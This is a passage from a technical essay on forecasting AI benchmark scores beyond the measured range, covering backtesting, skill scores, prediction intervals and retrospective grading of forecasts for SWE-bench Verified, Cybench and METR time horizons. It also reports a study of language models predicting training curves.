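Unlike the errors of the other methods, the judge's error did not grow as targets rose further above the strongest reference model. In all four subjects, the slope of its squared error against that distance was between −0.12 and 0.10 and could not be distinguished from zero. There were too few targets to rule out a moderate increase, but there is no sign of the sharp rise in error that regressions on sampled answers showed for stronger models.

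The method failed badly on the first reasoning models. The mathematics test used judges and reference models from late 2024 to estimate the capabilities of eight models from early 2025, five of which were reasoning models. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models, whose capabilities the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units, and 0.24 for the other three. Over all eight, the error was 3.97, worse than the baseline's 3.41. The regression on text features had an error of 578. Hiding the reasoning from the judge lowered its error on the reasoning models only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar reasoning text caused at most part of the error.

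These models were also stronger than the reference models, but the size of that gap alone does not explain the failure. On *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*'s overall scale for mathematics, two of the five were only about 0.8 units above the strongest reference model. In the next half-year, Kimi K2 Thinking was about 0.9 units above its strongest reference model, but the average error in mathematics was only 0.27. By then, most of the reference models were reasoning models too.

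A test with older and newer targets also suggests that being above the range of the reference models is not the main difficulty. In science, the researchers kept the reference models fixed and used them to place models from earlier and later half-years. The error was 0.14 for targets one half-year away and 0.59 for targets two half-years away, with no detectable difference between older and newer targets. If being above the range were the main difficulty, the older, generally weaker models should have been easier to place. The judge's accuracy seems to depend more on whether the target solves problems in the same way as the reference models. When the researchers placed the early 2026 models using reference models from 2023, the error in science was 10.39, compared with 0.25 with models from late 2025.

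## Testing predictions above the range, and how past ones fared

The language-model judge described above placed most new models well but failed on the first reasoning models. A forecaster who tested it in only one period could have concluded either that it works or that it doesn't. A fair test covers several periods, compares the method with simple alternatives, and shows how wide a range to put around each prediction. Publishing forecasts in advance is a harder test, though few published forecasts have reached their target dates.

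### Choosing the cut-offs

A backtest with one cut-off can succeed or fail by luck. Repeating the test with later cut-offs, as Pimpale and colleagues did with release dates, gives several results from the same data.

Splitting models by release date limits the fit to what a forecaster could have known at the time, but many later models are small and weak, so the test may involve little extrapolation. Splitting by capability avoids that problem, but the fit can then include weak models released after the targets and made with training methods that didn't exist when the targets came out. A forecaster can combine the two by fitting only models released before a chosen date and testing only on later models that score higher than any model in the fit.

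This leaves few tests, especially at long distances. Suppose eight models are spaced at tenfold steps in compute, and the method needs at least three of them to make a prediction. Moving the cut-off gives five predictions one step ahead, three predictions three steps ahead, and only one prediction five steps ahead. The tests also share models, so five errors provide less information than five independent errors would.

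Plotting each error, with its sign, against the target's distance above the range shows how quickly the method gets worse, which an average would hide. The distance can be measured in steps of compute, months or capability units. Errors of −2, −6 and −11 points at one, two and three steps suggest that the curve bends the wrong way. Errors of +5, −6 and +4 look more like noise.

Forecasters should also report errors separately for periods in which the training method changed. If a forecasting method misses by 2 points in three ordinary periods and by 14 in the period when reasoning models arrived, its average error is 5 points, which is not close to its error in any of the four periods. The forecaster can quote an error of 2 points for a model trained like its predecessors, and warn that the error may be several times larger for a model trained differently.

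### Simple baselines

The simplest baseline predicts that the next score will equal the last best score. Another extends a straight line fitted on the logit scale. A complicated method is worth using only if it beats both on the same targets.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, turn the comparison with the last value into a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast)/(error of repeating the last value)

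A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no more accurate than repeating the last value has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. The combined score for many forecasts uses the geometric mean of their error ratios. Skill matters most near a ceiling. If the record is 95% and the next model scores 97%, a forecast of 99% misses by only 2 points, but its skill is 0 because repeating the record would also have missed by 2 points.

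### Prediction intervals

A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the target's score 95% of the time. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the standard interval is

prediction ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here n is the number of measured models, x is the target's input, x̄ is the average input of the measured models, and s is the typical scatter around the line. The multiplier t is about 2 with many models and larger with few.

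The expression under the root is the variance factor. The 1 comes from noise in the target's own score. The 1/n comes from uncertainty about the height of the line in the middle of the data. The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further the target is from the middle.

In the running example, the measured models are at 0, 1 and 2 tenfold steps above 10²³ operations, so x̄ is 1 and the sum of squared deviations from it is 2. The table uses the logit line and a 100-question benchmark, for which sampling error is about 0.21 on the logit scale. The calculation assumes that this error is known and equal for all models, so the multiplier is 1.96.

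| Compute | Variance factor | Width compared with 10²⁴ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.33 | 1.0 | 33–57% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.83 | 1.2 | 46–73% |
| 10²⁶ | 3.33 | 1.6 | 57–86% |
| 10²⁷ | 5.83 | 2.1 | 66–93% |
| 10²⁸ | 9.33 | 2.6 | 74–97% |

On the logit scale, the interval at 10²⁸ is 2.6 times as wide as the one at 10²⁴, but both are about 23 percentage points wide because the S-curve flattens near its ceiling.

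The forecaster's choice of which models to add makes a large difference. A second model at 10²⁴ would narrow the interval at 10²⁸ by less than 1%. One at 10²² would narrow it by 25%, if the same line fits that far down, and one at 10²⁶ would narrow it by 37%.

Statistical software usually estimates s from the scatter in the data, which is risky with only three models. The invented scores lie almost exactly on the logit line, so the estimate is 0.016, less than a tenth of the sampling error. Even with the multiplier of 12.7 that applies to three models, the interval at 10²⁸ shrinks to 84–95%. The plain line through the raw scores fits perfectly, so the same procedure gives an interval of zero width around the impossible score of 105%.

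### Doubt about the shape of the curve

The formula assumes that the line is the right shape and continues to the target. The two ceilings fitted earlier to the running example show how much uncertainty this assumption leaves out. The table gives 95% intervals at 10²⁸ operations for each ceiling, on the original benchmark and on a much longer one with the same three scores.

| Benchmark | 100% ceiling | 80% ceiling |
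|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 74–97% | 69–80% |
| 10,000 questions | 90–92% | 77–78% |

With 10,000 questions, the sampling error is about half a point, and both curves still fit the three scores to within roughly that. Their intervals no longer overlap, so at least one must be wrong. Adding questions reduces the noise, but the forecaster still can't determine which curve to extend.

One remedy is to average over several curves. Each curve gets a weight, often proportional to e^(−AIC/2), where AIC is a measure of fit with a penalty for every number the forecaster had to estimate. The variance of the combined forecast is then

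(average variance within the curves) + (variance between the curves' predictions)

On the 100-question benchmark, the two curves fit equally well and receive nearly equal weights. The combined forecast is about 84%, with an interval of roughly 70–97%. On the longer benchmark, the first term is close to zero, but the second still contributes a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

Averaging includes only the curves the forecaster thought of, and it gives more weight to those that fit better inside the measured range. Its record is also mixed. When Zhao and colleagues predicted the loss curves of pretraining runs, an AIC-weighted average of curves had a skill of at most 0.46, compared with 0.66 for a neural network trained to extend learning curves.

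A forecaster can also give the ceiling a range of plausible values, for instance from a recheck of the answer key. Where enough backtests exist, their errors are probably the best guide to how wide the interval should be. If nine in ten past predictions made two steps beyond the data missed by less than 12 points, ±12 points is a reasonable 90% interval for a target two steps out. These errors include the effect of wrong curve shapes, because they come from predicting real models' scores. But they are a poor guide to errors under a training method that none of the backtests covered.

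### Forecasts for early 2026

A 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, which language models drafted and people checked, concludes that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to check its calibration (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). The forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025 are a useful exception, because they give separate numbers for January 2026 for simple set-ups and for the best available ones.

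| Benchmark and set-up | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple tools | 54% | about 76–77% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best system | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, best system | 66% | 82% |

The outcomes for the best systems come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 66% on Cybench, which consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. They also forecast 55% with simple tools, but the outcome of 82% is the best reported score, so it tests only the 66% forecast.

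For simple tools, the closest comparison is with scores from mini-SWE-agent, a basic program that lets a model type commands and read the results. SWE-bench's developers use it to test all models in the same way. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a best score of 76.8%, by Claude Opus 4.5. *SWE-bench Verified* (Vals AI, 2026), which covers separate tests with the same program, reports 76.4% for the best models available in January.

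The test conditions don't match exactly. Pimpale and colleagues gave models a file editor and a Python shell as well as a command line, but stopped them after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Opus 4.5 used about a million tokens per task in Vals AI's tests, so the token limit would probably have made little difference, but the message limit could have mattered. Neither table includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% in the original set-up, so scores can't be converted directly between the two set-ups. The difference in tools might explain some of the 22-point miss, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

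The forecasts implied that elaborate software would add 33 points to a model's score, but it added about 4. Newer models had probably learned in training to do much of what the software used to do, such as testing a fix and trying again. Nearly all of Pimpale and colleagues' data came from models that predate reasoning training, so they warned that their estimates might be too low. The estimates were too low for simple tools and for Cybench, but not for the best systems on SWE-bench Verified.

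Assuming that the previous record would stand would have given a less accurate forecast in both cases. The record on SWE-bench Verified was 71.7% at the end of 2024, so the forecast of 87% had a skill of 0.34. On Cybench, the record was 35% and the forecast had a skill of 0.66.

They also forecast when scores would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. For the best systems, their central date was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score was still 80.9% in late February 2026, but ten models had passed 90% in Vals AI's table by September, so the actual date fell inside the interval. For models using simple tools, their central date was January 2028. All ten models used simple tools, so that forecast was at least 16 months too late.

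One interval that contains the outcome is little evidence of calibration, because a method whose "95%" intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time would still succeed on a single forecast 70% of the time.

### What the SWE-bench Verified scores measured

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified make these misses harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. Some tests required a specific function name that was missing from the problem description, and others checked for features that the description did not include.

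That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them fairly, the real ceiling was about 84%, so a forecast of 87% from a curve with a 100% ceiling was bound to be too high. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions explained the low scores. It estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

Later scores exceeded any such ceiling. Claude Opus 5 reached 97% in Vals AI's tests, which leaves 15 unsolved problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that the audit faulted. Memorization may partly explain this. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems, so they had seen those problems in training. A model that has memorized the fix can supply a function name that the problem leaves out. Opus 5 was not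 in that test, and stronger models may also be better at guessing what a project's tests require, so memorization may not account for all 67.

Faulty tests therefore lowered scores and exposure to the answers raised them, but nobody has separated the two effects. Scores also depend on the test software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a major software upgrade in February 2026 raised models' scores significantly. A forecast should name the benchmark version and set-up that will be used to judge it, because otherwise two honest graders may disagree about whether it was correct.

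Even an accurate forecast of this score would have been a poor forecast of useful work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of software projects used in the benchmark reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests.

### METR's doubling time

METR first estimated in 2025 that the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of task at which they succeed half the time, doubles about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If these trends continued for two years, the slowest would multiply the time horizon by 13 and the fastest by nearly 300.

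The seven-month doubling trend turned out to be too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour on the revised tasks. Doubling every seven months would have given 3.3 hours a year later, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Excluding METR's public tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still more than twice the forecast. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) later put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put it at roughly four months.

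Grading such forecasts also requires a clear record of what was predicted. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included a graph of future time horizons. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that METR's 80% horizon had since grown at 0.66 times the pace on that graph. But the graph contained an error, and the horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind it.

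METR can no longer reliably test predictions for the strongest models. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and it has too few longer ones when a model succeeds on most of its longest tasks.

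Suppose, as an invented example, that a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, the longest available, and that its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. If it solves seven, its odds are 7 to 3, and its estimated horizon is 16 × 7/3, or about 37 hours. Solving one more nearly doubles the estimate, to 64 hours, and if it solves all ten, the estimate has no upper limit. These estimates are themselves extrapolations beyond the measured range, so they cannot be used to test another extrapolation.

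The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer. In the example, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the trend could continue for two more doublings before the tasks ran out. At one doubling every four months, that would take eight months.

### Surveys and expert forecasts

People have also forecast scores by judgment. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict scores for the end of that year, and Epoch AI published the results. The first column below gives the record scores, updated where OpenAI's announcement of o3 changed them, although some people had based their predictions on the older, lower figures.

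| Benchmark | Record when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (1 = expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |

RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, and OSWorld consists of simple tasks on a computer. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by only 7 points but has the lowest skill, because the record was already close to the outcome. *AI 2027* did worse on the same benchmark. When the record was 72%, it predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, so the forecast's skill was about −3.

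On RE-Bench, the survey's forecast was also much closer to the actual result of 1.13 than the trend curve of Pimpale and colleagues, which predicted 0.73 for January 2026 with little effort spent on tools. That result covers only five of the seven problems, so it does not strictly test the 0.73 prediction.

The survey's respondents were an unusual group whom AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters who expect rapid progress will look skilled whenever progress is rapid, so a single year of results can't show whether they read the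 evidence better or started from a more suitable assumption.

### Language models as forecasters

Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models can make such predictions. They collected 682 real training runs, showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run's curve, and asked it to predict the rest. The language models also received the run's settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code. This test is easier in one respect than most of those in the preceding sections, because the forecasters predict the same model later in its training rather than a different, stronger model.

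| Type of run | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, in initial training and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Reward, in reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs posted by the public | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Measured by skill score, the language models gained little on smooth loss curves over a method that sees only the curve. Their advantage was larger on the noisy reward curves, where about a third of Claude Opus 5's lead came from reading the description and code. Reading these is most useful when something is about to change. In one experiment, a code change took effect only after the visible part of the run. When told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 correctly picked which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs, while choosing whichever run was ahead at the time was right 46% of the time. A trend curve cannot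 use this information, and a language model can use it only if someone knows about the change and writes it down.

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%, but letting the models write programs and search the literature helped little. No method reliably identified runs that were going to fail.

The experiments also show how much a careless data split can make a method look better than it is. One predictor trained on past runs had a skill of 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the target's sweep (a group of runs that differ only in a few settings), and 0.28 when Zhao and colleagues removed them. If the fit includes runs closely related to the target, the test measures interpolation, even if the target itself is held out.
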